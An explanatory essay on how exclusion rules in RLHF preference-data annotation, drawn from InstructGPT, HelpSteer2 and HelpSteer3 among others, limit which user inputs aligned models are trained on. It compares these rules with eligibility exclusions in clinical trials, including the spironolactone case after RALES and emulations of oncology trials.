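# How exclusions during annotation shape which situations aligned models learn to handle

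## How preference data is made and where inputs drop out

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a large language model, a network trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Such a model can continue almost any piece of writing, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers correct this in a later phase of training that relies heavily on comparisons. A person called an annotator reads a prompt (the user's message) and two or more candidate responses, then marks which response is better. Records of these judgments are called preference data. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

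Annotation exclusion is any rule or choice that keeps an input, a comparison or an annotator's judgments out of the training data. For example, one user writes only "Should I tell her?" A tenant asks how to report a noisy neighbor, and refers to the neighbor by an ethnic slur. A third person types "missd my pill ystrday do i tke 2 now". All three have an ordinary reason to ask, but the first message has a fair chance of being excluded because it is ambiguous, the second because it is offensive and the third because it is badly written.

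Medical researchers call this a problem of external validity, which is how far a result found in the studied sample holds in the target population, the people a treatment is for. If a drug trial's eligibility criteria (its rules for who may enter) exclude patients with failing kidneys, the trial can show that the drug helps its participants without showing whether it helps those patients. For an assistant, the sample is the annotated population, meaning the inputs left in the training data after all exclusions, and the target population is whatever users send. Do assistants handle the excluded kinds of input worse because they were excluded? If so, how can a developer measure and correct the gap once the assistant is in use?

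The answer is uncertain. Ordinary web text is full of insults and misspellings, so a model with no preference data on the pill question has still seen spelling like that. But it may not have learned how to respond, such as whether to ask which pill the person means or send them to a pharmacist.

### One prompt's route

The fullest public account of how preference data is made is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since disclosed less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies and found that most of the usable detail came from the early papers.

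Ouyang and colleagues collected prompts from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. The team used nothing from customers who ran the models in production, so the pool was partial from the start. They then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared opening, kept at most 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered the training prompts for personal information. The resulting dataset was over 96% English. One of the sample prompts the team wrote to resemble real traffic asks for "five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and it would easily pass these filters if a customer typed it into the Playground.

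A model generated several responses to each input, and an annotator ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. The annotators were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Their instructions told them to try to infer what the user wanted, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. A ranking of nine responses breaks down into 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time. Researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project had agreed with one another at the same rate, so the disagreement is not a sign of carelessness.

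The pairs go to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over all pairs.

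A discarded pair contributes no term to that average. Suppose annotators split evenly over two responses to "Should I tell her?", one that gives advice and one that asks for details. If both verdicts stay in the data, the model learns to give the two responses similar rewards. If a developer drops the pair, the gap between the rewards depends on what the model learned from other prompts, and it may be large.

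In the last stage, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The reward model gives a score to any text, including a response to a kind of prompt for which no annotator ever compared responses, and the score doesn't show how many similar judgments, if any, it is based on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one purpose of the penalty is to stop the assistant from moving too far from the region where the reward model is accurate.

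Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the same chosen and rejected responses that would otherwise train a separate reward model, using the same Bradley–Terry formula. It doesn't need a reward model because it computes the reward from the assistant's own probabilities relative to those of its starting model. If the set of pairs is fixed, DPO has no later stage that could reintroduce a prompt dropped from the data.

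Models can sometimes handle kinds of input that were rare in their training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its training data contained very few of them. They left open how their models would behave on inputs where people disagree about the right response.

### Before, during and after annotation

Developers filter the prompt pool by language, topic, length and safety before anyone judges a response. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI removed InstructGPT prompts longer than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, includes code and multilingual prompts that its predecessor had left out. A safety filter may well remove the tenant's message because of the slur, even if the noise complaint is valid, and a filter for writing quality may remove the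 pill question. Exclusions this early leave the least trace, because no annotator sees the prompt and, as Chalkidis found, developers document their selection and filtering of prompts poorly.

During annotation, individual annotators can exclude inputs. Under the InstructGPT instructions, an annotator who could not tell what "Should I tell her?" refers to had to skip it. Annotators can also flag the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* leaves a sample out of reward model training if even one annotator marks both responses as invalid. That exclusion depends as much on the model that wrote the responses as on the prompt, so a question can drop out because current models answer it badly.

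After collecting judgments, developers drop ties and weak preferences, and many also apply a disagreement filter, which removes an item when annotators' judgments of it differ by more than a set amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends using three annotators per pair of responses and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Three people choosing between two responses can only split three to none or two to one, and two out of three is 67%, so only unanimous judgments pass. A unanimous trio contains three agreeing pairs of annotators, and a split trio contains one. If any two annotators agree 73% of the time, as in the InstructGPT project, then about 59% of trios are unanimous, and the filter would discard roughly two in five comparisons.

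Excluding an input removes a situation from the data, but excluding a comparison may not. A prompt with nine ranked responses can lose several tied pairs and still supply dozens of others, though the data loses the comparisons between closely matched responses. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so dropping the comparison also drops the prompt.

Excluding annotators can change the verdicts even when every prompt stays in the data. InstructGPT's screening favored applicants who agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and rankings, which excluded some dissent before annotation began. Annotators can also be excluded afterward. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

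### Reasons for leaving data out

There are good reasons for most of these exclusions. Ouyang and colleagues filtered out personal information so that their models would not learn sensitive details about customers that they might later repeat to strangers. Presumably such a filter removes a larger share of messages about illness, debt and family quarrels than of messages about spreadsheets, but few users would want the developer to stop using it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts what a company may do with personal data, and in most countries possessing or sharing sexual images of children is a crime, whatever the purpose.

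Cost is another reason to leave inputs out. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A developer with a fixed budget gains little by paying annotators to read messages they will end up skipping. Specialist questions cost even more because they need expert annotators. Someone who cannot read Tamil or check a proof can only guess which response is better, and the standard recipe gives that guess the same weight as an informed judgment. If no expert is available, leaving the question out may be the honest choice.

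Annotators' welfare is a reason to keep abusive and violent text away from them. Little of their work is visible from outside. Chalkidis points to press reports since 2023 of annotation outsourced largely to the Global South, which the developers' documents do not acknowledge. Not all annotators are shielded from harmful text, though. For an early version of Claude, Anthropic asked annotators to provoke the model into harmful responses and then choose the more harmful one. This added offensive prompts to the data, but they came from paid workers trying to break the model, not from people with ordinary requests, such as a tenant who swears about a neighbor while asking for help with a complaint.

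The scientific argument for excluding some judgments is that they are noise. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people readily answered questions on which they had no opinion, and in some surveys gave nearly random answers when asked again months later. Such answers carry no information about values, and a model trained on them learns accidents of wording and mood. They still object to filtering out items with high disagreement, because that also removes cases of real complexity. The two positions are compatible because inconsistency within one person differs from disagreement between people. Little is lost by dropping an answer that an annotator would change next month, but if two annotators would each repeat their opposite answers, their disagreement reflects something about the prompt. A disagreement filter treats both cases alike. A developer has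 to show annotators the same item more than once to distinguish them, which costs more money.

### AI models as annotators

As of 2026, AI models do much of this judging. The practice became popular with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model picks the response that better fits a written principle. Lambert estimates that a judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. AI feedback hasn't fully replaced human preference data, which the leading laboratories still treat as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as noisy but only slightly biased, and AI feedback as consistent but more biased, so its errors tend to be in the same direction.

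AI judges weaken several of the motives for exclusion because they are cheap, can read many languages, and spare contractors from reading abuse. Developers still filter the data, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a stage that scaled up to tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation. It kept a pair only if the recorded preference matched the verdicts of both a reward model trained on human-verified examples and at least one other automatic judge. Even a single judge can give inconsistent verdicts on the same pair. A small experiment, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), had an AI model judge 382 pairs twice and kept the 307 on which the two verdicts matched.

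The preference data for the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4 also left out close calls. An AI judge scored several responses to each prompt, and the developers kept only pairs with a large difference in score. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) states that on safety prompts, the best response also had to score above 3 out of 5. If the model produced only mediocre or bad responses to a safety prompt, that prompt therefore supplied no training pair, even though the model most needed training on prompts of this sort.

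The prompts used for AI feedback have usually been selected already. The LLM-jp-4 developers drew most of their prompts from datasets they had used for earlier training, so any gaps in those datasets carried over. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-centered models whose developers started from public preference collections and had the prompts regenerated as "high-quality instructions" before an AI judge compared any responses. Rewriting a prompt loses less than deleting it, because the topic is kept. But if the pill question were rewritten this way, its spelling would probably be corrected, and the assistant would be trained on the corrected version instead of the one the user typed.

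## What published annotation protocols leave out

Some of the most detailed public rules for leaving inputs out of preference data come from HelpSteer, a series of open datasets by the chip maker NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) discarded about 20% of their initial prompts as unsatisfactory without explaining what that meant. A language model wrote four responses to each of the 10,459 remaining prompts, or 41,836 responses, but the released dataset has only 37,120. Quality checks presumably removed the missing 11%. The later papers in the series are much more explicit about what was excluded.

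### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users voluntarily share their conversations. People are presumably more willing to share a funny poem than a question about a missed pill, so some kinds of input were probably scarce before NVIDIA applied any rule. The team then removed every prompt that a language detector classified as non-English, and used simple rules to remove prompts containing code. The annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States, and the team did not expect them to know other languages or programming.

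The sampling also departed from real traffic. The team grouped similar prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. If one topic has 500 prompts and another has 20, a prompt in the smaller topic is 25 times as likely to be chosen. The team then sampled across five levels of complexity, giving the highest level twice the weight of each of the others. Simple one-line messages are therefore probably rarer in the dataset than in real use, and unusual topics more common.

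In the NeurIPS version of the paper, however, Wang and colleagues write that the topics follow ShareGPT's own distribution, which they treat as a proxy for real use of ChatGPT. Both statements could be roughly true if the most popular themes had been split into more of the 1,000 topics. The largest themes are general and scientific questions (33.2%) and long-form writing (26.5%). The seven listed themes don't include health or personal relationships, although prompts about these may fall under the broader themes.

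Annotators had to skip a task if it contained personal information, required another language, required writing or understanding nontrivial code, or asked about the assistant itself. "Who created ChatGPT?" was acceptable, but a question about the license on the assistant's own outputs was not, since the two responses to each prompt always came from different sources and the question would have had no single right answer. The rule on personal information covers names, but a conversation that Wang and colleagues print as typical of the dataset is about calming the nerves of an acquaintance called Dana, who is about to resign. Annotators may have let a bare first name pass, or someone may have replaced the real one.

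Annotators were not supposed to skip a task because it was ambiguous or badly spelled, so they would have rated responses to both "Should I tell her?" and the misspelled question about the pill. They were told that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question. If a conversation opened with nonsense, they still had to rate how well the final response dealt with it. NVIDIA introduced some of this nonsense itself. About 29% of the samples have more than one turn, and for licensing reasons the team replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from another model, so a user's next message might respond to something the new reply didn't contain. Learning to recover from such a mismatch may not help a model much with a person who types badly.

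The treatment of unsafe material is less clear. Annotators had to flag harmful content, illegal activities, profanity and stereotyping, so they would have flagged the tenant's message with the slur. But the list of reasons to skip a task does not include unsafe content, and neither the description of data collection nor the guidelines includes a rule for removing flagged samples. The guidelines define the safety rating as a pass-or-fail judgment of the response. In one of their examples, a user asks a harmless question about eczema, and a response blaming the user's tainted soul fails. The released data has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but none for safety, so if the tenant's message stayed in the released data, the scores would not show that an annotator had flagged it.

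The rules for disagreement are easier to follow. Three annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it, and the team kept the three ratings closest to one another. The average was 3.41 annotators per sample, which implies that about a fifth of samples needed the extra two. Suppose five people rate a response 0, 0, 3, 4 and 4. Dropping both zeros raises the average from 2.2 to about 3.7, so a response that two of the five found useless enters the data as a good one.

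The team dropped a prompt and both its responses if the three remaining ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Wang and colleagues describe the cutoff as a compromise, since ratings can differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding.

NVIDIA and its annotation vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations. The disagreement rules removed about 21% of the ratings that reached them, from 341 to 270 per 100 samples, so most of the exclusions must have happened at other stages. Scale AI reviewed each annotation at least twice, and quality control removed the work of annotators who seemed untrustworthy or who regularly disagreed with others. The paper doesn't break the total down by cause, so readers can't tell how much of the excluded work was careless and how much was consistent dissent.

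Measured agreement rose as a result. The team used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after improvements to the process, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. Clearer instructions, including on how to rate responses to unclear prompts, explain some of this increase. But removing annotators who often disagree, and then samples with large disagreements, raises the figure automatically, so 0.791 is a poor guide to how often people agree about ordinary prompts.

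A reward model trained on the filtered data did well on the team's main test, RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model, built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on an older Anthropic dataset with more than 160,000 comparisons. The HelpSteer2-trained model scored 90.7% on the math and coding category, although HelpSteer2 contains no prompts with code. This is evidence that a model can do well on a kind of input excluded from its preference data.

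The comparison doesn't show that the exclusions caused the improvement, because HelpSteer2 also has responses from stronger models and more detailed ratings. The test also has weaknesses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that in RewardBench's math problems, the better and worse answers are formatted differently, so a reward model might choose correctly without checking the math.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

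NVIDIA's 2025 dataset includes much of what the company had previously excluded because it lacked qualified annotators. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 21.9% involve code and 19.9% are in 13 languages other than English. Annotators of code needed experience in software engineering, and those working in other languages had to be fluent. The dataset still leaves out Arabic and Hindi, and its coding prompts are all in English, so it doesn't cover a Korean programmer who asks for help in Korean.

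At the same time, the list of reasons to skip a task grew from four to eleven. The additions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* include requests for copyrighted text, for responses over 2,000 words and for knowledge of events after July 2024. Annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which rules out both the question about the pill and the guidelines' own example, "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" A year earlier, NVIDIA had used a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema to show annotators how to rate responses.

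Leaving out questions that annotators aren't qualified to judge is easier to justify in medicine, because a wrong guess about a dose could make an assistant more dangerous. But NVIDIA had hired specialists for code and science, so it could presumably have hired pharmacists too. The reward model will still score medical answers, based on judgments about other subjects.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excluded unsafe requests, whose treatment in HelpSteer2 was unclear. The team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, including any with profanity or stereotyping, and asked annotators to skip whatever the filter missed. It also used the prompts to collect written feedback. The tenant's message would probably never have reached an annotator. Regardless of the user's intent, annotators had to skip a novelist's request for the ingredients of a makeshift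 bomb and a request to imagine a patient with self-harm tendencies seeking help from a psychologist.

Another change removed some examples that could teach models honesty. In HelpSteer2, if a task needed internet access that the model lacked, annotators were to rate a response that admitted this above one that made up facts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators skipped such tasks as beyond the models' capability, along with requests to read a missing attachment or work from today's date. Users often send requests like these, and an assistant without the necessary tool still has to respond.

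The protocol handled ambiguous prompts better. "Should I tell her?" breaks none of the eleven rules, and annotators could tick a box to mark that a response should have addressed an ambiguity. The prompt could still be excluded later if annotators disagreed about whether to reward advice or a clarifying question.

Disagreement between annotators could exclude a pair from reward model training in two ways. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores closest together, dropped the pair if they still differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero counted as ties, which are in the public dataset but which the team did not use to train its reward models.

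When three annotators disagree about which response is better, at least one score is negative and at least one is positive. Even a −2 and a 1 are too far apart, so the pair survives only if every score is −1 or 1. The average is then one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero, and the pair drops out of training as a tie. If all three annotators favor the same response, the average is at least 1 in absolute value, so it never rounds to zero. The reward models therefore trained only on pairs where all three remaining annotators favored the same response, and as many as two dissenters may already have been removed.

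Dropping ties probably removes a larger share of comparisons in the restored languages than in the rest of the dataset. Scores in the English subsets cluster around 2 and −2, but scores in the multilingual subset peak near zero, so more of its comparisons would count as ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers two possible explanations. The multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, may have been more cautious, or the prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Although a fifth of the dataset is multilingual, the multilingual share of the training pairs is probably smaller.

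For the feedback data, Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to edit responses, but excluded any that most annotators had rated as not helpful, because these would need a complete rewrite. The data could therefore include criticism of the worst responses but no corrected versions of them.

### Older protocols and the large laboratories

Chalkidis's survey is the best overview of the rules for the commercial models, covering documents up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark two responses of similar quality as tied, then left ties out of the reward model's training. Anthropic used a comparison only if the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference. Unlike NVIDIA, it did not remove annotators for disagreeing, because it hoped to benefit from diverse views.

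At Anthropic, and at Meta for Llama 2, annotators wrote their own prompts. That leaves less to filter, but the resulting dataset covers only what annotators think to ask. People inventing messages are unlikely to write many like the one about the missed pill.

Meta's approach to close calls in Llama 2 shows that a developer doesn't have to delete them. Its annotators graded each preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". The training then demanded a larger gap in reward where the preference was stronger. In the notation used earlier, a margin $m$ enters the loss for each pair:

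$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}) - m\big).$$

The value of $m$ is large for a clear preference and small for a marginal one, so a marginal comparison still contributes to training but pushes the model less to separate the two responses. For Llama 3, Meta reported filtering out samples with similar responses before training the reward model, which leaves the clearer preferences. Meta also described removing text with too many emojis or apologies, but Chalkidis could not establish whether that applied to preference data or only to example responses.

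The table lists the main rules for five projects. The rules for Anthropic and Llama 3 come from Chalkidis, and those for InstructGPT come from both Chalkidis and Ouyang and colleagues.

| Project | Removed before annotation | Skipped by annotators | Removed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Personal information, near-duplicates, prompts over 1,000 tokens, prompts beyond 200 per user | Very unclear tasks | Ties |
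| Anthropic's early preference data (2022) | No pool to filter, since annotators wrote the prompts | No rule reported | Ties and the weakest preferences |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Non-English prompts, code | Personal information, other languages, code, questions about the assistant | Outlying ratings, distrusted annotators, samples with large disagreements (about 10%) |
| Llama 3 (2024) | No rule reported | No rule reported | Pairs of similar responses |
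| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Unsafe content, personal information | Eleven kinds of task, including unsafe requests and medical, legal, financial or insurance advice | Pairs with any "neither valid" vote, outlying scores, large disagreements; ties, from training only |

Much less information is available about the leading commercial models. Chalkidis found nothing on how Google filtered preference data for Gemini or Gemma, or how Alibaba did so for Qwen. OpenAI's documents since InstructGPT give no further details about how it selected prompts or filtered preferences. Alibaba did report selecting instructions for Qwen 2 partly by "intent completeness", on which "Should I tell her?" would score poorly. It is unclear whether Alibaba applied this criterion to preference data.

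Chalkidis suggests that, besides commercial secrecy, disclosure has declined because developers now write more about reasoning and new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and use more AI-generated data. A company's silence about filtering is not evidence that it has stopped. Smaller developers still publish some of their rules, as the 2026 report on LLM-jp-4 shows, but for most of the assistants that people use, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of messages the preference data excludes.

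### What annotators have to read

Excluding offensive text may protect annotators, but this depends on who excludes it. HelpSteer2's annotators had to read unsafe material to flag it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write in the conference paper's ethics checklist that they foresaw no risk for participants. They base this on guidelines that list hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content among the things to look for. The project passed an ethics review at Scale AI and an internal review at NVIDIA. Scale AI also runs a hotline where workers can report concerns anonymously, but it did not want the paper to disclose the workers' pay.

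Filtering before annotation is safer for workers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites it as the reason for expecting no particular risks. Some exposure remains, because annotators told to skip anything the filter missed have to read it first. The papers don't report how often this happened or how it affected them.

OpenAI instead kept some offensive material in the InstructGPT data, which burdened the annotators who had to read it. Chalkidis notes that the company selected annotators who were good at detecting sensitive content and had them mark whether each response was sexual or violent, gave harmful advice, or denigrated a protected group.

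Evidence on annotators' right to decline tasks is scarce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists eleven reasons for skipping a task, and none is the annotator's own distress. An annotator who had recently lost a parent would have no listed reason to skip a user's request for help with a eulogy. The vendors may well let people leave such a task, and Translated, which supplied the multilingual annotators, has a process for appealing bad ratings and disciplinary actions. But these descriptions of company policy don't show how many workers declined a task, or whether they lost pay or future work by doing so.

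### What the rules don't reveal

A written rule shows what a developer meant to exclude, but not how much the rule excluded. NVIDIA's papers don't report how many tasks annotators skipped for each reason, and the skipped tasks are not in the datasets. The rule on medical advice might have removed one prompt in a hundred or one in ten. The 10% of HelpSteer2 samples removed because annotators disagreed might be spread evenly across topics, or might include most of the questions about family conflict.

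It is also unclear how consistently annotators applied the rules. A question about sleeping better could count as medical advice or as small talk, depending on the annotator. A message can also break several rules at once, such as one in Hindi that contains a phone number and a swear word. If a developer then hires Hindi speakers, as NVIDIA did for other languages, the message will still be excluded because of the phone number and the swear word.

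Researchers could partly reconstruct what was excluded from the HelpSteer datasets by applying the published rules to ShareGPT and WildChat, which are both publicly available. WildChat is the collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied the newer dataset's general and scientific prompts. The original annotators used their own judgment, so this would give only a rough count of the messages each rule excluded, along with examples. Outsiders cannot do the same for the commercial assistants, because their developers publish neither the original prompts nor most of the rules.

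## What clinical trials show about excluding patients

In medicine, outsiders routinely estimate what share of patients a trial excluded. They apply its published eligibility criteria to the records of ordinary patients with the disease and count how many could not have taken part. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 such studies, covering 305 trials and 31 conditions. The median trial excluded 77.1% of patients, and only 16 of the 305 excluded fewer than a quarter. The rates varied widely by disease.

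| Condition | Trials examined | Median share of patients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 17 | 96.0% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 51 | 84.3% |
| Hypertension | 22 | 83.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7 | 81.7% |
| Heart failure | 25 | 65.0% |
| Breast cancer | 12 | 56.6% |
| HIV infection | 32 | 42.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4 | 34.9% |

Some of these figures are probably too low, because most of the 50 studies checked only some of a trial's criteria and missed patients excluded by the rest. Others are probably too high, because the study compared the trial with patients for whom the treatment wasn't really intended. In the estimates that He and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, trials still excluded an average of 59.9% of people with the disease, about 17 percentage points less than in the other estimates. Recent trials were not significantly more inclusive than those of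 the 1990s.

Old age and other illnesses account for many of the exclusions. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covers 52 studies of drug trials in cardiology, mental health and oncology. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that trial participants did not represent ordinary patients, or that the differences might limit external validity. Heart patients outside trials were older, more often female and more likely to have other diseases. An upper age limit applies equally to both sexes but indirectly excludes more women from heart trials, because women tend to develop heart disease later in life.

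Psychiatric trials often exclude people who misuse drugs or alcohol, or who are at risk of suicide. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues describe one study in which nearly 75% of patients with depression were ineligible even when the researchers kept only the exclusions they considered strictly necessary for safety. Removing the other exclusions would therefore not have made those trials representative.

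*Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* (Azoulay, 2022) reports an analysis of 125,316 people in the provincial cancer registry of Alberta, Canada, who had one of 11 common cancers. Under criteria that most cancer trials share, 38% were ineligible. The age limit of 75 alone ruled out 30,661 people, nearly two thirds of the ineligible group. Heart disease, the next most common reason, applied to 10,996. In *Broadening eligibility criteria and diversity among patients*, which used stricter cutoffs, 52% of cancer patients were ineligible, and those aged 75 or over had about three times the odds of exclusion of those under 50.

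Trial designers have reasons for narrow criteria besides safety. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues explain that a treatment's effect is easier to detect when participants are similar, and that patients with several illnesses are more likely to leave a trial early, which can spoil the comparison. He and colleagues accept that some exclusions are plainly right, such as keeping a medicine from people who are allergic to it. But they cite an estimate that 84.1% of trials published in leading general medical journals between 1994 and 2006 had poorly justified exclusions.

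Only evidence about what happened when doctors treated the excluded patients can show whether a trial's result was wrong for them, and these percentages don't provide it.

### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone is a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, or hyperkalemia, can stop the heart, and failing kidneys are bad at removing potassium. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested the drug in patients with severe heart failure and reported in 1999 that it cut the risk of death by 30%. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, an article on treating heart failure, RALES excluded patients with creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, or potassium above 5.0 mEq/L. Among the patients enrolled, 14 of those on the drug (2%) and 10 of those on placebo (1%) had severe hyperkalemia, a difference that could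 be due to chance.

Doctors adopted the treatment quickly. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) analyzed Ontario records on more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older. It focused on patients recently hospitalized for heart failure who took an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug that can cause dangerous hyperkalemia in combination with spironolactone. In this group, the spironolactone prescription rate rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Hospital admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. For 2001, the researchers estimated 560 more admissions than expected and 73 more hospital deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 120 for the deaths. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, although doctors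 prescribed the drug to save lives.

Many of the new patients were unlike those in RALES. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* compares the trial's participants, who were 65 years old on average and 27% women, with patients in ordinary care, who were 78 on average and half women. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes an American study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES and 31% of the patients had creatinine or potassium above the trial's limits.

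Other researchers dispute how much harm followed. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues examined everyone in Tayside, Scotland, who received the drug between 1994 and 2007. Co-author Tom Fahey called the results reassuring in a University of Dundee announcement and said that patients in the community could benefit from the drug, though monitoring was essential. But the Tayside data don't show that the drug is safe for the patients RALES excluded. Of the heart failure patients there who developed hyperkalemia, 76% had an earlier creatinine reading above 220 µmol/L, which is the RALES limit in different units.

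The disagreement is partly about the cause. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* attributes much of the hyperkalemia to improper use, including prescribing the drug to patients outside the RALES criteria. Poor monitoring could also harm patients who met every criterion. In the Ontario figures, admissions rose along with prescriptions, but a province-wide trend can't show how much of the rise came from kidney disease and how much from missed blood tests. There is still a strong case that kidney disease is a danger in itself, because the mechanism is well understood. A British government safety notice, *Spironolactone and renin-angiotensin system drugs in heart failure* (2016), warns that the risk of severe hyperkalemia is greatest in patients with marked kidney impairment.

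It is also hard to learn from later records whether excluded patients benefit. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to repeat RALES with ordinary patients by matching those who took spironolactone with similar patients who didn't. Just over 80% of the treated patients survived the first year, close to the rate in RALES, but they seemed much more likely to die than their matches. The probable explanation is confounding by indication, meaning that doctors gave the drug to patients who were already sicker in ways the matching didn't capture.

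Excluding kidney patients from RALES was reasonable, because the drug might have killed them. Kidney patients came to harm when doctors prescribed it to them anyway.

### Relaxing the rules for lung cancer trials

In other cases, exclusions seem to have made little difference to the result. Liu and colleagues described such a case in *Nature* in 2021, using software called Trial Pathfinder. The software applies different combinations of eligibility criteria to the records of already treated patients, then compares survival between treatments as a trial would. They used criteria from 10 trials and the records of 61,094 Americans with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. Azoulay reports that dropping the criteria that had little effect on survival raised the average number of eligible patients from 1,553 to 3,209.

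The hazard ratio, which measured benefit, is the death rate on the new treatment divided by the death rate on the old one, so a value below 1 favors the new treatment. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the ratio fell by 0.05 when the team relaxed the criteria, so the treatments looked slightly better in the broader group. Only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. Cutoffs for blood pressure, albumin and some blood cell counts were among those that barely affected the ratio.

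These results come from records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments, and the estimate includes ineligible patients only if a doctor chose to treat them. It therefore leaves out the frailest people, whom no doctor would have given the drug. The evidence is good enough to question particular blood test cutoffs, but not to justify dropping every restriction.

In a later study, *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025), Orcutt, Chen and colleagues found a larger problem using data from the same health records company. They emulated 11 major trials of treatments for lung, breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death and used it to divide the patients in each emulated trial into thirds. They measured benefit by how much longer the median patient lived on the new treatment or,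 in four trials, by how much longer the cancer took to progress. The benefit was typically smaller than in the published trials, by 2.3 months for low-risk patients, 4.2 for medium-risk patients and 5.7 for high-risk patients. In KEYNOTE-189, a trial of an immunotherapy drug for lung cancer, the published gain was 11.4 months, but the emulation found a gain of 4.0 months in the low-risk group and 0.4 months in the high-risk group.

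Formal eligibility criteria explained little of this. When Orcutt and colleagues applied each trial's full criteria instead of a few basic ones, the gain in median survival changed by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. But three months is a loose standard, because the high-risk group's entire benefit was smaller than that in most of the trials. Even among patients who met the full criteria, the average gain in the emulations was three months shorter than in the published results, so some of the shortfall may come from the records or the method.

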